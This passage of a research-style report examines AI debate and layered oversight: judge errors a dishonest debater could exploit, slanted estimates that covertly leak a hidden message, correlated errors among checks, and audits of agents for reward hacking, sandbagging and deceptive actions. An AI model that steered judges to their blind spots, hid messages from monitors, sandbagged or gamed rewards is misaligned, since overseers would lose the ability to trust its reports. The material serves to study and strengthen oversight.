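Voudouris and colleagues (2026) examine what happens if a debate ends on a small question that the judge consistently gets wrong. They conclude, according to Carro and colleagues, that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win.

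A debate with 20 rounds and two choices in each can end on any of about a million questions. A judge who answers 99% of them correctly still gets about 10,000 wrong. A debater could not plan around errors that varied randomly from one occasion to the next, but if the judge always gets the same questions wrong, a debater can learn which ones and steer towards one of them. The opponent also influences where the debate ends, which puts some of those questions out of reach, but a dishonest debater may need only one.

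Human judges seem vulnerable to gaming. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), researchers had people judge debates about stories and explain their verdicts. In 196 responses, one debater had used an argument designed around a bias in human reasoning, and the judges sided with that debater in 121, or 62%. That figure alone doesn't show how often judges would have chosen the same side without that argument. Judges who relied on physical evidence in the story tended to be more accurate, although the sample was small.

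Voudouris and colleagues propose juries as a possible defence, because a debater would then need to find an error that most jurors make. If each of three jurors is wrong on 1% of questions, and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong on only 0.03%. Of the million possible endings, about 300 would fool the jury, compared with 10,000 for a single juror. Finding one would be harder but still possible, and jurors with a shared bias would provide much less protection.

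The jury experiments by Carro and colleagues are relevant to some open design questions, such as whether jurors should discuss the case or simply vote. But their debaters argued for assigned statements and were not trained against the jury. The experiments also measure a jury's average performance, while Voudouris and colleagues are concerned with the worst case a debater can cause.

### Steering with true statements

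A debater can also influence a judge without winning a false verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and one debater shows this with accurate evidence. That debater also wants the judge to conclude that neglected maintenance caused the damage, though nobody asked about the cause. It can choose winning evidence that also points towards maintenance. The verdict is correct and every statement is true, but the judge also forms a belief that no one has tested.

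Even an honest choice of evidence can carry information of this kind. Suppose one cracked joint is enough to prove a bridge unsafe, and three quarters of the cracks are on the north side if the cause was neglect, but only one quarter if it was not. If the system picks a crack at random and reports one on the north side, a judge who started at 50% has reason to raise the probability of neglect to 75%. A system with a stake in the answer could favour north-side cracks and push the judge further towards neglect, whatever the true cause.

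Holland and colleagues analyse how a defender can leak a hidden message in doubly-efficient debate. The rules have to tolerate small errors in the defender's estimate at each step, because honest estimates vary. A defender can therefore slant its estimates slightly in one direction and still win about as often as an honest one. One slanted estimate reveals almost nothing about the message, but the information adds up over the debate. If each estimate is off by Δ and there are T steps, the information revealed grows at least in proportion to Δ² × T until the message is out.

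For a calculation that is not very sensitive to individual judgements (K = 1), the paper's constants give a tolerated slant of about 0.04 percentage points. With a slant that small, Δ² × T reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps. This figure is rough because the theorem leaves out a constant factor, but it suggests that this channel matters mainly in very long debates. Choosing which true evidence to present, as in the bridge example, needs far fewer steps.

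The paper's remedy lets the challenger object to a consistent slant over the last W steps. Averaging over 100 steps makes random errors ten times smaller, so the challenger can detect a slant ten times smaller. Under the proposed rule, a defender with a large enough slant wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest defender still wins at least 60% of the time when its claim is true. W must be at least 256 to catch the largest slant the original rules are guaranteed to tolerate, and the judge has more to check as W grows. The remedy covers only persistent slants in numerical estimates.

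These results are theoretical, and they measure how much a transcript reveals, not how far it sways a judge. But they do identify a limit to what a critic can offer, because a critic whose reward depends on the verdict gains nothing by correcting a misleading impression that leaves the verdict unchanged. A developer who evaluates debate only by counting correct verdicts would also miss the problem. This is no reason to prefer consultancy, since a single adviser is equally free to select evidence.

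### Is an opponent better than a reviewer alone?

A reviewer working alone has to find each flaw and decide whether it matters. An opposing model rewarded for exposing errors can take over the search, and its incentive stays the same from the first item to the thousandth, while a human specialist gets tired. It is unclear whether the opponent needs to be trained for this role. If an ordinary model instructed to criticise does just as well, developers could get the same benefit without training an opponent that may learn to bluff.

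Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on debate, examined this in 2026 by selecting among answers instead of training a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. The researchers calculated how accurate the solver would be if it always submitted whichever of 10 or 20 solutions the judge rated highest. This selection puts pressure on the judge much as training does. If a judge mistakes a wrong solution for a correct one only 3% of the time, the chance that it accepts at least one of 20 wrong solutions is 46%.

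On programming tasks, selecting solutions only for the judge's approval made them more likely to win that approval but less accurate. Adding an ordinary critique removed this effect. Also selecting for the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference to accuracy. Extra computing alone does not explain the benefit, because debate also did better than giving the solver a larger thinking budget on programming tasks and puzzles. On formal proofs in Lean, the larger budget did better than debate, and letting the solver reply to the critique lowered accuracy.

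Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that training with a critic that did not learn worked no better than training with the judge alone, and they concluded that the two players must train together. The results may be compatible. Arcadia Alignment selected among answers to one question at a time, so the solver had no chance to learn what the critic tends to miss. Over a long training run, the solver could learn what the judge and critic together miss, because adding a fixed critic improves the check but leaves it fixed. Arcadia's researchers also say that their data, from 28 questions in the main experiments, can't rule out a benefit from stronger critics.

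In experiments so far, adding an opposing critic has helped the judge only under some conditions. Kenton and colleagues trained a model with and without a critic, and the model judge stayed reliable for much longer with one. They limited what the critic could say and used problems with definite answers. In a similar comparison by Wells and colleagues, the critic learned to exploit the judge. None of these 2026 experiments trained a model against human reviewers with and without a critic, so the claim that a person judges better with a critic than alone is still an extrapolation.

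An experiment to settle this would train copies of one model on fuzzy work in three ways: with a judge alone, with a fixed critic, and with a critic that learns. Each would get the same amount of computing. Training would have to run well past the point where accuracy first levels off, because a fixed critic should begin to fail there if the explanation above is right. Experts would grade a random sample of the work that each judge accepted, and their grades would not be used in training.

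The experts would need to grade about 435 accepted items for each method, or 1,305 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of bad work from 10% to 5%. At three working days per research paper, that would take one person more than 15 years. The first versions of the experiment will probably have to use short extracts instead. A reviewer working alone can search an extract more thoroughly than a full paper, so these versions may understate how much an opponent adds on a full paper.

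## Do the layers make the same mistakes?

Adding a debate or an expert to a pipeline helps only if the new check catches faults that the other checks miss. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 items were bad. The automated check missed 50% of them, debate missed 40% and the expert missed 30%. Every layer checked every item and the misses were independent, so 12 bad items passed all three checks.

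Suppose instead that 10% of the bad items, or 20, have a fault that no layer can see. For example, everyone involved might believe that a certain statistical method suits the data when it doesn't. If each layer still misses as many bad items overall, its other misses must fall among the remaining 180:

| Layer | Bad items missed | Invisible to every layer | Other misses | Miss rate on the other 180 |
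|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check | 100 | 20 | 80 | 44.4% |
| Debate | 80 | 20 | 60 | 33.3% |
| Expert | 60 | 20 | 40 | 22.2% |

All 20 invisible items pass. For each of the other 180, the chance that all three layers miss it is 0.444 × 0.333 × 0.222 = 0.033, so about 6 of them pass as well. The total is 26 instead of 12, although each layer is as accurate as before. A developer who tested the layers one at a time could not tell the two cases apart.

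Adding more layers would not help much if they all had the same blind spot. A second expert who also missed 30% of bad items would cut the number that pass from 12 to about 4 if all misses were independent, but only from 26 to 21 if this expert shared the blind spot. At least 20 would still pass, however many such experts were added.

For two checks, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of bad items that both miss:

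p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two layers' miss rates, and r is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent. The first term is the overlap expected if the misses were independent, and the second is the excess. In the example, 23.3% of the bad items are missed by both the automated check and debate, instead of the expected 20%, so r is 0.14. For the other two pairs of layers, r is 0.17 and 0.21. Correlations this small are enough to more than double the number of bad items that pass all three layers.

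### Programs written separately

Engineers relied on mistakes being independent long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority output. In a related design that controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, two separately written programs ran side by side, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much.

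Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a trusted version.

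Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others gave the right output on more than 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the tests. If failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog. On two tests, eight programs failed.

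Students with varied backgrounds still made the same mistakes. Programs from different universities shared faults, and the one by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several with others. One shared fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. When they do, the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, depending on which point is at the corner, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson attribute this to a poor grasp of geometry, since the specification was clear.

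About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may remove mistakes that only one programmer makes and leave those that many make. The early layers of a pipeline could have the same effect. In the example above, 10% of the bad items have the shared fault at the start, but 77% of the 26 that pass every layer have it.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them. The experiment had tested one small program, and its original conclusion was fairly modest. Knight and Leveson wrote that the method might still work, but less well than independence predicts.

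A repeat of the experiment with AI coding agents supports both parts of that conclusion. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents write 69 programs from the original specification, varying the agent system, model and programming language. They then ran the 48 programs that passed the initial tests on a million more. At least two programs failed together on 429 of these tests, compared with about 115 if failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

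Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 tests on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 68% never failed. If the failures had been independent, the average for a group of three would have been less than one failure per million tests. An organisation that bought three versions would therefore have fewer failures, but it would badly underestimate the remaining risk if it multiplied the error rates.

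### Language models that fail together

Different companies train their language models on much of the same text, using similar methods, so their models may well make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also choose the same ones more often than chance. But more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

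A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is checking will approve the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model as the judge and marking other models' answers against its own. The judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted mistakes it shared with them. It underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. Scalable oversight is mostly about cases like the second, where the judge is weaker than the model it checks.

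Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, with more capable models making more similar mistakes. They compared only models from different developers and measured how much their answers matched beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. AI judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the same questions (51% against 41%).

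If the trend has continued, upgrading every layer to the best available model would reduce each layer's error rate but make the remaining errors more alike. Both studies used models from early 2025 or earlier, and mostly multiple-choice questions, so they provide little evidence of how strong the effect is when today's models check a research paper.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what shared errors do to a panel. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. A standard formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation r between the errors of k judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

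k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. A majority of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Adding judges would hardly help, because when errors have a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges is worth only about 2.6 independent ones (1/0.39). Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

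People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the panel's errors may be defensible readings. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result. The nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent ones on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a test in which they chose the better of two chatbot answers.

If the layers in the 200-item example were as correlated on average as Kohli's judges, none of the three could catch about 20% of the bad items. Those 40 items would pass, along with about 2 of the other 160. The total of 42 is lower than the 60 that the expert alone would miss, but much higher than 12.

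This calculation assumes that the correlation comes from items that no layer can judge correctly, but the correlations between pairs of checks cannot show whether that is true. Suppose three checks each miss 100 of 200 bad items, and each pair has 50 misses in common, as independence predicts. Those 50 items could be different for each pair, in which case the third check always catches what the other two both miss. Or they could be the same 50 items for all three pairs, in which case those items pass all three checks. The miss rates and pairwise correlations are identical in the two cases.

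No vote among models, and no system that picks one model's answer, can be right on a question that all of them get wrong. Josef Chen (2026) proves this in general in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and recommends measuring directly how often all the models fail on the same question. Chen gave 67 models 330 competition mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17, or 5.2%. An estimate based on correlations between pairs of models had predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The test also measured only whether models could solve the problems. A model that can't solve a problem may still notice the flaw in someone else's solution, so all 67 might accept the same wrong solution less often.

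Combining different methods of supervision has not reliably solved the problem either. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a project with researchers from Anthropic, examined ways to get truthful answers from a model on tasks that people can't check. One approach trains the model on easy questions with known answers, in the hope that the skill carries over to hard ones. Another uses no known answers and looks for judgements that are consistent with each other. The researchers tried combining the two, and also averaging several versions of the same method.

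The combinations sometimes did better than the individual methods, but none worked reliably. When statements differed in some conspicuous way, most methods detected that difference instead of the intended one. On political claims, for instance, they tended to sort statements by political leaning instead of truth. One kind of averaging avoided this mistake but failed in a similar test with online comments, where the conspicuous feature was toxicity. Many methods also gave results with as much confidence on questions of political opinion as on mathematics.

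All the methods combined in these experiments drew on the same model, Llama 3.1, from 2024. The results suggest that averaging several readings of one model can't be relied on to remove an error that all the readings share. The experiments didn't test a pipeline in which a program, a debate and a person check finished work.

### When the evidence shares an assumption

All these measurements depend on somebody knowing the right answers. Bowkis and colleagues consider fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, and their argument is the most serious objection to layering. They do not oppose scalable oversight in general, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, co-wrote the original proposal for debate.

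They argue first that the expert at the top of the pipeline can share a mistake with other experts, sometimes for a long time. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travelled through a substance called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. If the agent, the debaters and the expert all accept the same mistaken idea, passing the work from one to the next will not expose it.

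Bowkis and colleagues list reasons to expect shared errors in AI-generated research. Copies of one agent have the same weights and training data, and agents trained against the same reward model pick up its biases. Human reviewers also share biases, and whole groups of papers may use the same method or start from the same assumption. The correlation between errors can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every result that depends on models being unable to do this fails at once.

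In the last step, people add up the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new AI model is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. An example with invented numbers shows how much a shared assumption matters. Suppose the model initially has a 50% chance of scheming, a safe model always produces a reassuring paper, and a scheming model does so half the time. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the probability of scheming to 1 in 1,025 (about 0.1%).

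Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, the papers would look reassuring whether or not the model was scheming. With this shared risk, the probability of scheming after ten papers is about 9%, roughly 94 times as high as without it. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would barely change that probability, even if each were sound apart from that assumption.

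The results of a pipeline can mislead in the same way, by making one piece of evidence look like three. Suppose the script ran, the debate found no flaw and the expert approved the agent's research paper. If all three checks relied on the assumption that the test data resemble the data people will use the detector on, they provide only one piece of evidence on that point.

Debate doesn't yet offer a good way to deal with this, according to Bowkis and colleagues. Most protocols split a claim into smaller ones and assume that the answers are easy to recombine. That assumption holds when the conclusion follows logically from the parts, but recombining the answers is much harder when each part is a probability and the uncertainties are linked. A developer could have an agent choose a few key papers, so that people have fewer links to think about, but the result would then depend entirely on the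 agent's choice.

The objection is strongest when a decision can't be reversed. Physicists eventually gave up the aether because experiments went against it, and other researchers can test the agent's detector on new data and find that it doesn't work. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with deciding whether a powerful AI model is safe to release, where the first sign of a mistake could be a disaster. Their argument gives good reason to doubt the figure of 12, but they don't estimate how common shared errors are, so we can't tell from it whether the real number would be closer to 26 or to 60.

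### Making the layers differ

Developers can try to choose checks that fail in different ways, most obviously by using models from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models from five families, which judged whether short claims were true. The researchers read these judgements using simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

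The formula for two checks explains why the benefit was so small. Only about half of the shared errors came from the correlation, and the rest would have occurred even if the models' errors were independent. Making each model more accurate reduces both parts. The rate at which both models accepted a false claim varied far more between individual pairs than between the averages, from 0.5% to 29%. In each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. A developer should therefore measure how often a particular pair of models errs together rather than infer it from their names.

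Exact checks probably share fewer mistakes with the other layers, because their gaps come from what somebody forgot to specify. That advantage shrinks if the same model writes both the program and its tests, since it may leave the same case out of both, as the students did with the 180-degree angle.

Gorbett and colleagues measured how much a simple exact check adds to learned ones. They gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both has made a mistake, and a program can detect this without knowing which claim is true. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted, depending on the dataset. The check can't detect a mistake when a model accepts the false claim and rejects the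 true one, because those answers are consistent. It also requires pairs of opposite claims, and most claims in a research paper don't come in such pairs.

People who judge the work before they see the AI's verdict might also make different errors from the AI. In Shi and colleagues' results, reported earlier, panels of people working without help were wrong on 37.5% of the items, and the Sonnet model was wrong on 34.7%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 13% of the items, but both were wrong on 22%. The correlation calculated from these figures is 0.39, as high as the average among Kohli's model judges, although the tasks were different and some items were probably hard for everyone.

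When the panels saw Sonnet's three best answers first, the share of items that both got wrong rose to about 28% and the correlation rose to 0.62. Seeing the answers may not have caused these increases.

Reviewers who record a view first may still revise it towards the AI's errors, as in Recchia and colleagues' experiment. A pipeline could therefore keep the first verdict and treat any disagreement with the AI as a reason to escalate. Reviewers should also record their verdicts before they talk to each other, because judges who are right sometimes give way to a majority. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth about four to six independent judges, roughly twice the figure for the nine models, but leaves open whether mixed panels of people and models would do better.

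Random audits can reveal errors that the automated layers share, if the auditor doesn't share them. Suppose a second expert with the same blind spot, who also misses 30% of bad items overall, rechecks everything that passed in the first example. This expert would find only about 5 of the 26 bad items, so the pipeline's error rate would appear to be less than a fifth of its true value. A larger sample would not fix this; the auditor would need another source of information, such as a repeat of the experiment on new data.

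Auditing the items most likely to be wrong can save a lot of time on familiar work. Gorbett and colleagues trained a program to take claims that two models had both accepted and rank them by how likely they were to be false. In the top tenth of its ranking, 31–48% of the claims were false, compared with 5–18% in a random sample. The program was much less useful on datasets it had not been trained on, where it ranked a false claim above a true one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At least some audits of new kinds of work should therefore be random, because nobody yet knows what the layers miss there.

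### A measurement that would settle it

The most useful number would be the share of bad items that every layer accepts. To measure it, researchers would have to run every layer on every item, including items that an earlier layer would normally settle, without showing any layer another's verdict. They could then compare that share with the miss rate of the best single layer and the product of all the layers' miss rates, both calculated from the same data. In the 200-item example, these are 30% and 6%, and the shared fault puts the true share at 13%. With 200 bad items, the margin of error around 13% is about five percentage points, which is small enough to rule out both 30% and 6%.

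A test of that size can't support claims about very rare failures. If three layers each miss 5% of bad items and their errors are independent, one bad item in 8,000 gets past all three. A few hundred bad items are enough to check each layer's 5% miss rate, but confirming the combined rate directly would take about 24,000, with none getting through. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* makes this argument about software that lives depend on. It concludes that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently when the required failure rates are extremely low. Anyone who quotes such a rate for a layered pipeline is also assuming that its layers fail independently.

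To answer Bowkis and colleagues, the experiment would also need fuzzy work whose quality somebody can establish by other means. They suggest research projects finished after the model's training cutoff, so that the researchers know the outcomes but the training data doesn't include them. They also propose having one team instruct an agent to hide errors in a set of papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. Planting errors is a convenient way to get enough bad items, but it covers only faults that somebody thought of. Papers that looked convincing and later failed to replicate would be a better test of blind spots that people and models share.

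The test items also have to be hard enough. Irving wrote in an online discussion that experiments on scalable oversight have mostly been "too underpowered in various ways" to detect obfuscated arguments, in which neither the opponent nor the judge can find the flaw. If an experiment used only easy faults, the layers would catch nearly all of them, and the experiment would miss the cases in which every layer fails.

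Researchers would then need to repeat the measurement after training a model against the whole pipeline. Training rewards whatever passes, and in the example most of the bad items that pass have the fault that no layer can detect. A pipeline that misses only 13% of ordinary bad work could therefore miss a much larger share of the bad work from a model trained on its verdicts.

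## Do pipelines in use save expert time?

Organisations already run layered checks on AI-written code and proofs, on logs of agents' behaviour, and on prescriptions. None of the four pipelines described here has a measured figure for the share of bad work that passes every layer, but each gives some idea of what experts still have to do.

### Code at OpenAI

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated reviewer that reads every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code. By October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. It can search the whole codebase and run the code. In tests, a model with this access caught more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the changed lines.

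The automated reviewer comments on a code change, and the programmer who wrote it decides how to respond. Programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of comments, and over 80% of the reactions they leave are positive. These figures are only a rough guide to accuracy, because a programmer may ignore a correct comment or make a harmless edit to satisfy a wrong one.

The reviewer comments on 36% of changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors act on 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. If each Codex change received at most one comment, authors would correct about 17 in every 100. The other 64% of Codex changes receive no comments, and the figures don't show how many of them contain bugs.

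OpenAI deliberately lets the automated reviewer miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. When training Codex it makes the opposite choice, since a training check can afford to be oversensitive. For the deployed reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues consider a comment worth making if

P × S − V − (1 − P) × A > 0

where P is the chance that the comment is right, S the cost it saves if so, V the cost of checking it, and A the harm from a false alarm. Suppose a missed bug costs an hour later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 15. The comment is worth making if it has more than a one in three chance of being right.

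Checking can take much longer than that. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) recalls dismissing comments that turned out, after an hour of investigation, to be correct. If every check took an hour, even a comment certain to be right would save only as much time in this example as it took to check. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to grade the comments also struggled to judge comments on code they did not maintain.

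Trębacz also said that people had begun to treat a clean review as proof that code was safe. The written account calls over-reliance a serious risk, but reports that fewer accepted changes now need a later bug fix. It gives no figure, and better coding agents could have produced the same trend. The same underlying model also writes and reviews the code, so it may miss its own mistakes. When the researchers cut the computing available for review, the share of known bugs that the reviewer found fell faster for Codex's code than for code written by people.

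These results are a year old, and OpenAI has since moved on to its GPT-6 models. The coding agent and its reviewer have probably both improved, but it is unclear whether the reviewer has kept up with the agent.

### 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. About 45% of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's post on Lean. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts…* (2026).

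Nobody has to follow the 325 machine-checkable proofs line by line. But someone still has to confirm that each formal statement, including its definitions, matches the theorem in the manuscript, and that the code covers the whole main result. Mathematicians also have to judge whether the result is new and worth knowing. For the other 397 or so manuscripts, they have to check the argument as well.

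Checking all 722 manuscripts would take 2,166 working days at three days each, the estimate used earlier for a short but careful check. If the manuscripts with proof code took only half a day each, for reading the formal statement and its definitions, the total would fall to about 1,350 days, a saving of over a third. Nearly 90% of that time would go to the manuscripts without proof code. Half a day may be far too little for a result that rests on thousands of lines of definitions.

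The three withdrawals out of 722 count only errors that somebody found within a day, so they don't give an error rate. Lean would catch a sign error in a proof, but not one in the statement being proved. One mistake apparently affected all three withdrawn manuscripts, so a single model's errors may well come in groups.

### AI agents as auditors

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated what a large group of AI agents had done. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens per transcript, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours for each, or 65,000 hours for all of them.

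The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, often with the help of sub-agents. The model calls cost about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript, and OpenAI covered this with free credits. The agents selected passages for the investigators to read and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

Wijk and colleagues checked as many of the findings as they could by hand, but short passages were hard to interpret without a lot of context. The agents' reports were also long and often didn't highlight what mattered most. The investigators had to rely heavily on the agents' conclusions.

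They caught some errors, though not always quickly. One agent left a lot of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An automated search for one kind of tampering flagged 96 transcripts but missed several other cases.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One failed to say clearly that an action was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another agent to review the account, it suggested that the first had been too harsh, so adding a second check of the same kind moved the result further from the truth.

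Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. But nobody had that much time, so the review would not have happened without the agents, although using them lowered confidence in its findings.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, later tested this kind of audit on transcripts that METR's human reviewers had already labelled. When set to raise false alarms on 5% of innocent transcripts, the best auditing models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Researchers had typically instructed the models to sandbag, so cases that arise without instruction may be harder to spot.

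How much reading this saves depends on how common the bad behaviour is. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts contain sandbagging, and the auditor flags 800 of those and 4,950 that don't. People then read 5,750 transcripts instead of 100,000, but only 14% of what they read contains sandbagging, and the auditor misses 200 cases. If only 100 transcripts contained sandbagging, under 2% of the flagged ones would contain it.

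Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case. If x is the share of transcripts with sandbagging, the auditor flags 0.8x + 0.05(1 − x) of all transcripts, so a flagged share of 5.75% implies that x is 1%. This estimate is accurate only if the auditor's error rates are the same on new transcripts as on the labelled ones, and people have to label more transcripts to check this.

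### Prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

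Only the last stage can save much of the physician's time. The service starts at $4.99 a month. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, two minutes of review would use up a patient's first payment.

The first two stages are a weak test for rare mistakes. If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 60% chance of not occurring in the first 500. Whether the state finds such mistakes later depends on the size of the weekly sample and on what patients report.

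The agreement also keeps some of the accountability that a physician's signature would otherwise provide. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the pilot lasts 12 months, the company may not use its terms of service to escape legal liability for harm caused by the system's outputs, and it may share data with outside auditors vetted by the state.

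The Utah Department of Commerce set conditions for moving to lighter review in a separate pilot on prescription renewals, run by the company Legion. A physician must agree with more than 98% of the system's first 250 decisions before any prescription goes to the pharmacy, and with more than 99% of the next 1,000 in a review afterwards. Review then continues on monthly random samples. The first condition allows up to four disagreements, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 3.7%, and the second allows up to nine, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%.

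Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety. Physicians who see the system's decision before forming their own may agree too readily, as reviewers did in the experiments on AI advice described earlier. Disagreements may also be harmless. In another renewal pilot, run by Doctronic, reported incidents ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board still signed a letter of concern, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

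Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that such pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous". That is true, but a pipeline in which a physician reviewed every case would save little time. The objection would be stronger if the samples were too small to detect a rise in errors after full review ends.

### What it takes to justify skipping review

Utah's limits of 100 and 500 patients are round numbers. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) calculate how many expert verdicts an organisation needs before it can release some AI answers without review.

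In the main test, one model answered questions about financial reports, and a stronger model scored each answer from 0 to 1 and gave feedback. The first model could revise its answer up to nine times. A release rule sets the score an answer must reach and how many attempts the model gets, and every question without a passing answer goes to an expert.

To choose a rule, the organisation runs the system on trial questions and has experts judge the answers that pass. It approves a rule only if the verdicts are strong evidence that fewer than 5% of the released answers are wrong, and then picks the approved rule that releases the most answers. If no rule is approved, experts handle everything. The procedure has at most a 10% chance of choosing a rule that breaks the 5% limit.

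Cho and Sun repeated this 30 times for each number of expert verdicts:

| Expert verdicts | Average share of questions released without review |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5% |
| 2,000 | 11.5% |
| 3,000 | 17.5% |
| 5,000 | 24.2% |

Every question went to an expert in 27 of the 30 runs with 1,000 verdicts, but in only one run with 5,000. The other 29 runs all ended with the same rule, which requires a perfect score within ten attempts. It released 250 of 1,000 new questions, and three of those had wrong answers, an error rate of 1.2%.

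A thousand verdicts were usually too few to approve the rule requiring a perfect score, because most of them concerned the two rules with lower minimum scores. Answers reached those lower scores far more often, so at most about 130 of every 1,000 verdicts were about answers with a perfect score. By the researchers' formula, 88 such verdicts are enough to approve the rule if they contain no errors, and 128 if they contain one. At an error rate of 1.2%, 130 verdicts would contain one or two errors on average.

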